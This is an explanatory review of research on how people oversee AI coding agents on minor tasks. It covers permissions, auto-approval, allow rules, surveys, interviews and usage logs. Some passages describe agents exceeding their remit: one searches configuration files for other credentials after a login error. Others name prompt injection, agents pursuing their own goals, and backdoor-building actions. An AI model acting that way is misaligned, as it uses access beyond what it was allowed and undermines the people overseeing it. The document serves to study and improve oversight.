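# Does delegating low-stakes tasks to AI agents reduce the oversight they receive?

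## What separates a minor task from a low-risk agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind behind chatbots, uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents by their use of such tools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) adds that an agent plans its own steps towards a user's goal. Its interviews with 17 developers did not count software that only auto-completes code as agents.

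People give agents many small jobs, such as tidying a folder, fixing a failing test or restarting a server. Most of the evidence on this comes from software developers, who took up agents early. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, 31% of developers used agents. A smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the share at 59% (both cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

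A task is minor if little is lost when the work goes badly. The agent doing it may still not be low-risk, which would require that little be lost whatever the agent does while working. A small job therefore may not need less oversight than a large one.

### How an agent gets its access

An agent on someone's computer usually acts through that person's user account, so it can do roughly what the person can do. Anthropic's security documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example. In manual mode, the agent asks before its file tools touch anything outside the folder where the user started it. This boundary is only a request for permission, so a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can still write anywhere the account can if the user approves it.

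The user's account often gives an agent access to more than the computer itself. Developers keep passwords, keys and access tokens in configuration files so that programs can log in unattended, and an agent that can read those files can log in too. A network connection lets it download software or send data out. Users can also connect it to services such as e-mail and code hosting, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit the security of the servers behind them.

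Settings can restrict an agent, so two people can type the same request and grant very different amounts of access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex has no network access on a user's machine and can write only in the current workspace, but one option turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. According to Anthropic, file tools, connected servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the machine.

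### How people oversee an agent

Oversight here means everything people do to direct, watch, check and correct an agent, and it starts before the agent does. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of it among their developers:

- setting limits beforehand, for instance with a list of things the agent may never delete;
- planning together, where the developer and the agent settle an approach and break the work into pieces;
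- monitoring in real time, which includes reading the agent's log and stopping it midway;
- reviewing the finished work.

A permission prompt requires a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In an example from Anthropic's permissions documentation, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts without requesting a person's approval each time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model, called a classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it rates unsafe.

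In February 2026, Anthropic described a product that by default required users to approve each action. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. A developer who has never changed the settings now answers fewer prompts, which is not evidence of how careful the developer is.

These forms of oversight do not substitute well for one another. Someone who approves nothing by hand may still be watching and ready to interrupt. A person may also read every line of the finished code and still miss a harmful action because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code.

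### Three kinds of stakes

Task stakes are the loss if the agent does the requested work badly. Access stakes are the worst loss the agent could cause with the permissions and credentials it holds during the task. Perceived stakes are how much the person delegating the task believes could go wrong.

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to delete old test files from a project on a laptop. A configuration file on the same laptop holds credentials that allow changes to the company's live production database, which contains customers' orders. The agent runs under the developer's account and has network access.

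- *What a bad result costs.* The agent deletes a test that was still in use, or leaves some old ones behind. The developer restores the file from version control, which keeps earlier copies of the project, and loses a few minutes, or an afternoon if nobody notices for a while.
- *What the access permits.* The agent can delete anything else the account can delete, including documents with no backup. It can also read the configuration file, log in to the database, and alter, erase or copy the orders.
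- *What the developer is likely to think about.* Test files, and perhaps whether the agent will delete too many of them. Nothing in the request mentions a database, and the developer may have saved those credentials a year ago for some other job.

So the task stakes are low, the access stakes are high, and the perceived stakes probably sit close to the task stakes.

Minor tasks have caused real damage, and an agent asked to clean up test files could end up deleting customer orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it takes more initiative than the user would approve, it misjudges how far an action reaches, someone has planted instructions in material it reads, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The first two would be enough here. Suppose the old tests left dummy records in a database. The agent treats those records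 as part of the clean-up, looks for a way to log in, finds the production credentials and mistakes the live database for a test copy. The search for credentials is plausible, since the same post describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

Access stakes describe the worst an agent could do with its access, regardless of how likely that is. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public programming interface appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. This is reassuring about what agents usually do, but the figure covers only the actions they took, so it could be low even if the agents had very broad access.

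The gap between task stakes and access stakes can close or even reverse. Under Codex's default settings, an agent doing the same clean-up must ask before connecting to the database, which lowers the access stakes but not the task stakes. An agent working in a sealed container to draft a load calculation for a bridge has little access but a very important task.

Perceived stakes are harder to determine because they depend on what a person happens to see. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they understand agents mostly through observable outputs, changes and logs. Stored credentials rarely appear there. The test-suite prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a command but doesn't list what that command could access. However, 82.2% of survey respondents asked about permissions were more willing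 to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. Perceived stakes shouldn't be defined as mistaken, because they sometimes reflect an agent's access. How often they do is an empirical question.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, because an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. An organisation could follow the advice about tasks and still ignore the advice about access, as the invented developer has done.

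### Why access outgrows the task

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that agents reach files and services through access controls that people built for human users and conventional software. Much of agents' excess access comes from these controls. An employee's account covers the employee's whole job, so an agent that uses it for a five-minute task has permissions for the whole job. Salerno and colleagues add that operating-system permissions were never meant for fine control. One of their interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

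Excessive permissions were common before agents existed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test software automatically, in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. In one vendor's cloud data, accounts used 1% of their permissions. These extra permissions persist because their holders almost never use them. That is less reassuring with an agent, which chooses its own steps and, according to the same paper, often picks a tool with more privilege than the step requires.

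Saved approvals add to what the account already allows. When a Claude Code user answers "don't ask again" to a shell command, the program stores an allow rule, which approves a whole class of commands in advance. The rule applies to every later session in that repository, so an approval given with one task in mind still applies during later ones. (Approvals for file edits end with the session.) A rule may also allow more than the user expects. In Anthropic's example, a rule that allows anything after `devbox run`, which runs commands in a project's development environment, also allows a command that deletes the current folder. Many users set such broad rules for convenience. Auto mode drops the ones known to be dangerous, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them is incomplete.

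Keeping an agent's permissions narrow also takes effort. Under the principle of least privilege, each task gets only the permissions it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and observes that organisations settled for permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. The same problem arises faster with agents, because the access they need can change from one request to the next. The first request of the day may need only read access to one repository. The next, to fix a failing build, needs write access, and the one after that may need another repository. The user can either change the permissions each time or grant all of them once.

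Developers also have to choose how much access to give the agents they build. Agents are useful because they are flexible, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says this flexibility "tempts developers to expose broad tool inventories and credentials" from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent whose owners grant it wide access to finance systems and e-mail "to reduce friction", and review its permissions only when they first deploy it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. But narrowing permissions takes about as long for a trivial job as for an important one, so people have the least reason to do it for trivial jobs.

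### Three claims in one question

The worry about minor tasks runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that people check an agent's work less when they think the task is minor. A good test would give comparable people the same agent, with the same permissions and sequence of actions, and tell a randomly chosen half that the work is throwaway and the rest that it is important. It would then measure how long they look at prompts, how often they interrupt and how much they review.

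Another claim is that the missing checks would have caught harm. Researchers could test this by planting harmful actions in an agent's work and comparing how many are missed by people who check as they normally would on a minor task and by people who check closely. If both groups miss just as many, the reduced checking has not let more harmful actions through. The kind of check matters too, because even thorough code review won't reveal that an agent read a password.

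The remaining claim is that access makes the harm large. A researcher could test this with few or no human participants by running the same wrong action under narrow and broad permissions and comparing the damage. In the invented example, the same botched clean-up would run on a laptop with the production credentials and on one without them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Even if all three are true, less checking might still be sensible, depending on how much effort a check takes and how rare the harm is.

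Everyday data rarely isolate any of them, because minor tasks differ from major ones in other ways. Complexity is the obvious confounder. Changing one number in a live payment system is dangerous despite being simple, and a large, complex prototype is harmless if nobody will ever use it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers they studied seldom watched agents live because the delegated pieces were small and finished quickly. That explanation is about size and speed, so it would also apply to a small piece of a critical system.

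Users' experience can also confound comparisons between tasks. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve more often than newcomers and also interrupt more often, so if they bring different work, a comparison of tasks is partly a comparison of users. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between 11 kinds of activity explained 2.1%. Stakes may still matter, because the activities were categories such as testing, documentation and planning, and stakes can vary within a category. For example, a test run can be harmless on one machine but reach a live database on another.

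## Do developers say they check minor work less?

Many developers say they do, at least in interviews. Developers in two studies described checking agents closely on important work and lightly on minor work, and engineers at Anthropic gave similar accounts. The larger surveys are less helpful because their questions are mostly about whether people check AI-written code at all, or which tasks they delegate.

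### What people said in interviews

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without looking closely. Eight were students, and the group used AI for writing and studying as well as programming. They said their level of checking depended on the perceived stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One interviewee wouldn't use AI output directly for "high-priority or high-value" work but accepted it more readily for low-stakes work. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A third accepted lower quality when rushing.

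Someone who gives an agent a trivial job at the end of a busy day, after a month of good results, has several of these reasons at once to check less. Nobody can tell from interviews like these how much of the drop comes from the stakes. The interviewers may also have prompted the answer, because their guide included a question about whether the importance of oversight depends on "the task or the consequences of an error", and few people would deny that it does. The guide also included an open question about what differs between the times people check carefully and the times they don't, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report which question produced which answers.

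Some of the light checking was deliberate. One interviewee knew about the habit and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another admitted that it might go unnoticed on a really busy day, and a third caught themselves only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees can only report lapses they noticed at some point, so the interviews probably undercount lapses.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who were more experienced. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and nearly all used agents several times a week. How strictly they reviewed an agent's work depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's changes to existing code more strictly than a person's. But a developer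 who only wanted a prototype to demonstrate, and didn't care about its design, was fine with "letting the agent just run wild".

This is the clearest account of stakes changing oversight, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish adding to an established codebase from building something from scratch, which is not quite the same as distinguishing important work from minor work. An established codebase also has many more interdependent parts than a prototype, so the developers may have been responding to complexity.

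Developers may also have checked minor work less because the agents had limited access. One developer, who gave agents "unrestricted" autonomy on ground-up projects, also described trying agents out in a sandbox. If the prototypes ran there, light checking suited the agent's limited access as well as the task's low stakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not report whether the prototypes ran in the sandbox.

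### Why they rarely watched agents work

Most of the 17 developers never actively looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that the delegated pieces were too small to need watching. Developers had split up their work partly to make the results easier to test and review, and one estimated that, on production software, an agent finished a piece in between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

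The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody compared small pieces of work with large ones. It also doesn't fit the prototypes well. Developers reviewed prototypes least, yet one developer described prototype runs of 20 to 25 minutes, long enough to be worth watching. Low perceived stakes explain the light review of those runs better than speed does.

A third possibility is that watching the agent wasn't worth the effort. Two developers found it inefficient and unreliable to correct an agent midway, and one of them usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. A person who expects to start over anyway loses little by waiting for the result, unless the agent does something irreversible in the meantime, such as deleting a database.

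The sample limits how far these findings generalise. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets for running agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents short tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research on longer and more complex tasks.

### How developers shorten a review

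Between reading every line and reading nothing, the developers had found several shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes, or the agent's summary of them, for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

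One developer who took the last of these shortcuts reported having reviewed every line of a feature they had shipped in Go, a programming language they had been unfamiliar with a month earlier. The developer said the lines "looked legit". This would count as a thorough review if measured by lines read.

Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers used these shortcuts because agents produce so much code, and because every correction can change other parts of the program and force another full review. They do not tie the shortcuts to minor tasks, so developers may check important work less thoroughly than their accounts suggest. That would narrow the gap in oversight between important and minor work.

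These shortcuts are also unlikely to reveal a harmful action that leaves no trace in the code, since it wouldn't be in the plan and the tests would probably still pass.

### How well people judge their own checking

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment, which gives a rare chance to compare what people believed about their checking with what it achieved. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and could program in Python, most of them at an intermediate level. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function and put it straight into the participant's file. The researchers controlled the quality of the code:

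- In two tasks it was correct.
- In two it had an obvious fault. The automatic checks failed, and a comment pointed to the problem.
- In two it had a *silent defect*: the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks.

Participants had to pass those checks before handing in their work. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

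One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was almost as high for missed defects (4.12) as for fixed ones (4.30).

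The 39% overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable function wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The gap between confidence and success is more informative than the success rate alone, because participants were highly confident on both easy and hard tasks.

#### Why the checks failed

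Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. The trouble came afterwards. In 23 cases the extra checking was too general to target any particular risk. In 40 cases, participants examined a risk that came from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (Two more fixes came about in other ways.)

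Someone who checks a minor task carelessly might have missed the problem even with more effort, so the missing checks might not have caught the harm. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They did some extra checking in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but in the second round they aimed those checks better and understood the results better. At least one had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions", which people have less reason to suspect in ordinary work.

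Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have found the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes looking.

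#### Stakes and past success in the experiment

One participant explained that high-stakes work would get more checking, but "these tasks felt low stakes". This directly expresses the idea that people check minor work less, and it comes from someone who had just done the checking, but it is only an explanation after the fact. All six tasks were laboratory exercises, and the researchers never told participants that one mattered more than another, so the study had no high-stakes group for comparison.

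It is unclear whether the laboratory setting made participants check the code more or less carefully than they would at work. If most of them felt that nothing depended on the code, they may have missed defects they would normally have caught. But they also wore glasses that recorded their gaze and, after every task, had to rate how thoroughly they had checked. This observation may have made them more careful than most people are when an agent tidies their files.

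The experiment provides more evidence about past success, which one interviewee gave as the reason for no longer checking. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This pattern resembles automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has usually worked. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and participants overall did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

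#### Which self-reports to believe

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. When people reported being more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, people who gave themselves high ratings in general had not measurably checked more than those who gave themselves low ones.

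So a developer who reports checking throwaway code less than production code is more believable than one who says "I always check", because the first is comparing their own tasks. One developer's "always" may be another's "usually". Even comparisons between a person's own tasks deserve caution, because the correlation between a person's thoroughness rating and time spent was only 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those participants gave their ratings straight after each task, while interviewees were describing habits from memory.

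### What the surveys measured

Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, most of them in software engineering, in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). According to the report's headlines, 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet only 48% always check it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history).

Both figures are based on how many people chose "completely agree". Only 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", so the 96% includes people who somewhat agreed and people with no opinion. The checking figure counts people who completely agreed with "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Another 27% somewhat agreed. It is unclear what somewhat agreeing with "always" means, but many of these people presumably check most of the time. In the same survey, 95%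 reported spending at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

Sonar's figure also doesn't measure whether developers check minor work less, because the statement's wording doesn't distinguish between high-stakes and low-stakes work. A developer who reads every line of payment code but never looks at prototype code can't completely agree with the statement, and neither can one who skips checks at random.

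Sonar did ask about different kinds of project, but only whether AI was involved in them. The share of respondents whose team or company used it was:

| Kind of work | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Prototypes and experiments | 88% |
| Internal software for non-critical work | 83% |
| Customer-facing applications | 73% |
| Business-critical or mission-critical services | 58% |

AI use is more common in less important work, though more than half of respondents reported using it in critical services too. Sonar's report does not give separate figures for checking in each kind of work.

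Two further details make the 48% a poor measure of how people oversee agents. Only a quarter of respondents said their team or company used agents regularly, so many answers were probably about chatbots and code suggestions. The statement also covers only the period before a commit, and code that nobody reads by then may still go through a colleague's review or static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it. Of the 799 people who answered a question about static analysis, 57% said their team used it on AI-generated code.

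Sonar has a commercial interest in the results because it sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code. The report's last chapter presents SonarQube as essential for verifying AI code. Some respondents came from Sonar's user community, which it thanked in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, and users of a code-checking tool may check more than other developers do. This doesn't make the answers false, but a wide gap between distrust and checking helps sell the product, and the gap looks widest when only "completely agree" counts.

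In late April 2026, Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about agents. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), says that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and that 60% block them from making system changes without approval. This block applies to a kind of action, so if a developer leaves it in place for every task, it protects the system whether the agent is tidying a folder or working on a major release. The developer could then read less of the agent's minor work and still limit the damage it could do.

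We don't know how many people lift the restriction when a job looks harmless. Concern about agents has fallen in general. The share of people who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using them dropped from 56% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 44% in a later survey, and the share for accuracy dropped from 57% to 47%. Over the same period, daily use of agents at work rose from 14% to 37%. Good experiences with agents might explain the drop in concern, but the two surveys reached different people, which might also explain it.

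### Choosing minor tasks is not the same as checking them less

Developers prefer to give AI the less important work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of a survey by the programming tools company JetBrains, found that developers would like to delegate mundane tasks and stay in control of complex and creative ones. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reported much the same about the company's own staff, based on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. They kept high-level design and decisions that required "taste" for themselves. They delegated work that was self-contained, boring or easy to verify, or whose quality wasn't critical, such as throwaway code for debugging.

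This concerns which jobs developers give to agents, so it doesn't show that they check minor work less. Suppose a developer has 100 minor jobs and 100 important ones. The developer gives an agent 90 of the minor jobs and 20 of the important ones, and reads half of the agent's results in each group. Minor jobs then account for 45 of the 55 unread results, more than four-fifths, even though the developer checks both kinds at the same rate.

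The reasons Anthropic's staff gave also affect checking in different ways. If engineers choose jobs they can verify quickly, a brief look may be a complete check. Boredom probably reduces checking, since Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees named interest in the task as one reason they checked. A dull job might get little attention even if a lot depended on it.

Some engineers delegated simple work in areas they didn't know well. One left most infrastructure problems to Claude because they weren't difficult, but admitted to not knowing Git, which keeps the history of a project's code, or the Linux operating system very well. The commands for these seemingly easy jobs can delete files or overwrite work, and the person who has to approve them may not recognise a bad one.

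Many of Anthropic's staff started by delegating simple tasks and moved on to harder ones as their confidence grew. People new to agents would then be delegating minor work when they trust the agent least and perhaps check it most. A survey that compared minor and important tasks without accounting for experience could find that developers check minor tasks as much as important ones, or even more.

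Anthropic asked its employees about something close to checking, which was how much of their work they could "fully delegate" to Claude. More than half answered 20% or less. When explaining why, engineers described validating Claude's output, especially when the work was complex or high-stakes. This supports the idea that they check important work more. But Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification and others to mean light verification. Respondents also gave a share of their whole workload, in bands of 20 percentage points, without having to say which tasks it included. Their habits may not be typical either, because they work for the company that makes the agent.

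Agents also add minor work that would not otherwise exist. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including small tools and fixes for minor annoyances. This work has no earlier level of checking to compare with. The total amount of unchecked minor work could still grow, because people are doing more minor work overall.

No survey appears to have asked developers directly how much they review minor work compared with important work. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in different activities, and Salerno and colleagues asked whether an isolated environment made people more willing to grant permissions, but neither asked about the importance of the task. In a better survey, researchers would ask each developer to recall the last minor job and the last important job they gave an agent, and what they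 read, ran or approved in each. They would also ask what the agent had access to, because checking less in a sandbox is a different choice from checking less next to a live database. Since the answers would come from memory, researchers would need to compare them with logs of what the same developers did.

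## What do usage records show about when people watch agents?

Unlike interviews and surveys, usage records don't depend on people's memory of their own habits, but so far they don't clearly show that people watch agents less on minor work. In Anthropic's logs, people were involved in simple tasks more often than in complex ones. Public records of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they join a project, are mixed. The best evidence that minor work gets less oversight comes from a large sample in which some projects merged agents' tests without human review far more often than agents' bug fixes.

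None of these records shows how much the person thought could go wrong, so researchers have to infer it from the complexity of the work or the type of change.

### People were more involved in simple tasks

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. A tool call is one action, such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic used Claude to estimate, from each call's context, how complex the task was and whether a human was involved. People were involved in an estimated 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

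If people neglect minor tasks, and simple tasks are mostly minor, then simple tasks should get less oversight than complex ones, but they get more. Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A person can approve a single edit, but hardly every action needed to build a compiler. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Anthropic couldn't test the second explanation on this sample because it can't see how long these users have been using agents.

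Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves stakes. A simple task can still be dangerous, so the 87% is an average over trivial edits and dangerous ones. It could be 87% even if people watched the dangerous edits closely and neglected the trivial ones.

The measure of human involvement is also imprecise. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages handles text from humans who aren't steering it. The percentages are therefore upper bounds. This mistake may be more common on simple tasks, such as moderating a message, in which case the real gap is smaller than 20 points.

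Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic set no strict criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. It then averaged the scores across groups of similar calls:

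| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Sending automatic meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks that systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

These examples fit the idea that people leave agents alone when little can go wrong, but Anthropic chose them because they were extreme, and other extreme groups don't fit. One group, building disguised backdoors to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that many of those calls were security tests. The risk scores are also Claude's judgement, not the user's, and an agent can act independently while someone watches it. The study breaks down human involvement by complexity but not by risk, which would have been more useful here.

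### Experienced users auto-approve more and interrupt more

In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

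Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, and an interruption is some evidence that the user was paying attention.

The same figures could also mean that users check less. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't show whether they read along and saw no problem or weren't watching. Most interruptions don't seem to be safety checks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but concern about danger was not among the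 common reasons.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. In Claude Code, people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex, whereas on the public interface, human involvement falls as complexity rises. Complex work can therefore appear to get more or less oversight than simple work, depending on what researchers count. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so users get fewer reminders to check on simple tasks.

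Anthropic reports auto-approval and interruptions as separate averages, so the people who auto-approve more may not be the people who interrupt more. Comparing the same users' interruptions in auto-approved and manually approved sessions would help show whether people interrupt more when they auto-approve.

Some people have probably moved from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Watching lets a user interrupt a long, misguided rewrite of a program, but it is a poor replacement for approval when an action is fast and irreversible, such as a command that deletes a database in a second.

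Less intervention isn't necessarily negligence, though, since people should step in less often if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Neither trend is specific to minor tasks. If experienced users leave auto-approve on for everything, they manually approve fewer actions on both minor and important work.

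### What a single tool call leaves out

Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged each call separately for both figures, but harm can come from a combination of calls. For example, an agent that reads a configuration file and then uploads a file to a website may have published a password, even though each call is ordinary on its own.

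Many sessions can also include an irreversible action even if only a small percentage of calls are irreversible. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action is about 55%. The rate per call doesn't show how these actions are distributed across sessions, but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as e-mailing customers. Most sessions would then have a chance below 55%, and some would have a much higher one.

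Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs, so quick errands may be underrepresented. An agent that edits files 300 times is 300 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that sends a single message. Anthropic also can't see later checks in its customers' own systems, where a person might review everything before it takes effect.

### Approving prompts but rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve 97. Distinguishing careful review from reflexive approval requires planting dangerous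 commands, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved one.

The rate at which users reject plans is good evidence that they don't agree to everything. However, people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a request to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. The contrast still suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to individual commands, which they rarely refuse. A plan describes how the agent will do the job, so it bears mostly on task stakes, while the agent uses its access through individual commands.

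Neither figure separates minor tasks from important ones. Anthropic published both figures to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode, so it had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective.

Many users no longer see some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. It is unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, about 48% of active users have a very broad rule, which is nearly everyone who has a rule. In the second, about 24% of active users do.

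62% of users have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Some of those sessions may run in sealed containers, where bypassing prompts is much safer, but the post doesn't give a number.

### When a rule outlives the task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy some sample data. The agent keeps asking permission to run short Python scripts, so the developer saves a rule that allows every command starting with `python`. A month later, the developer asks an agent in the same repository to update customer records in the live database. The agent uses a Python script, which runs without a prompt because of the rule saved during the trivial job, even though the developer may consider this job important and be willing to check it.

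Auto mode drops such broad rules only while it is on, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

There is no published data on how often this happens. Anthropic reports how many users have rules, but not what they were doing when they saved them or which later commands the rules let through. A company with access to session logs could find out by recording which task the user was doing when they saved each rule and in which later tasks the rule suppressed a prompt.

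Carry-over would also make the effect of stakes harder to find. If an approval rule set during a minor job also removes prompts from serious ones, records will show little manual approval on either. A researcher could conclude that stakes don't affect checking, even though the low stakes of one job had reduced checking on all the others.

### Do reviewers comment less on minor changes?

AIDev is a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Its most-used subset covers 33,596 pull requests submitted up to August 2025 to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). A language model labelled each one by type, such as documentation, test, feature or bug fix. Comparing how people review these types is the nearest available test of whether the perceived importance of a task affects how people check it.

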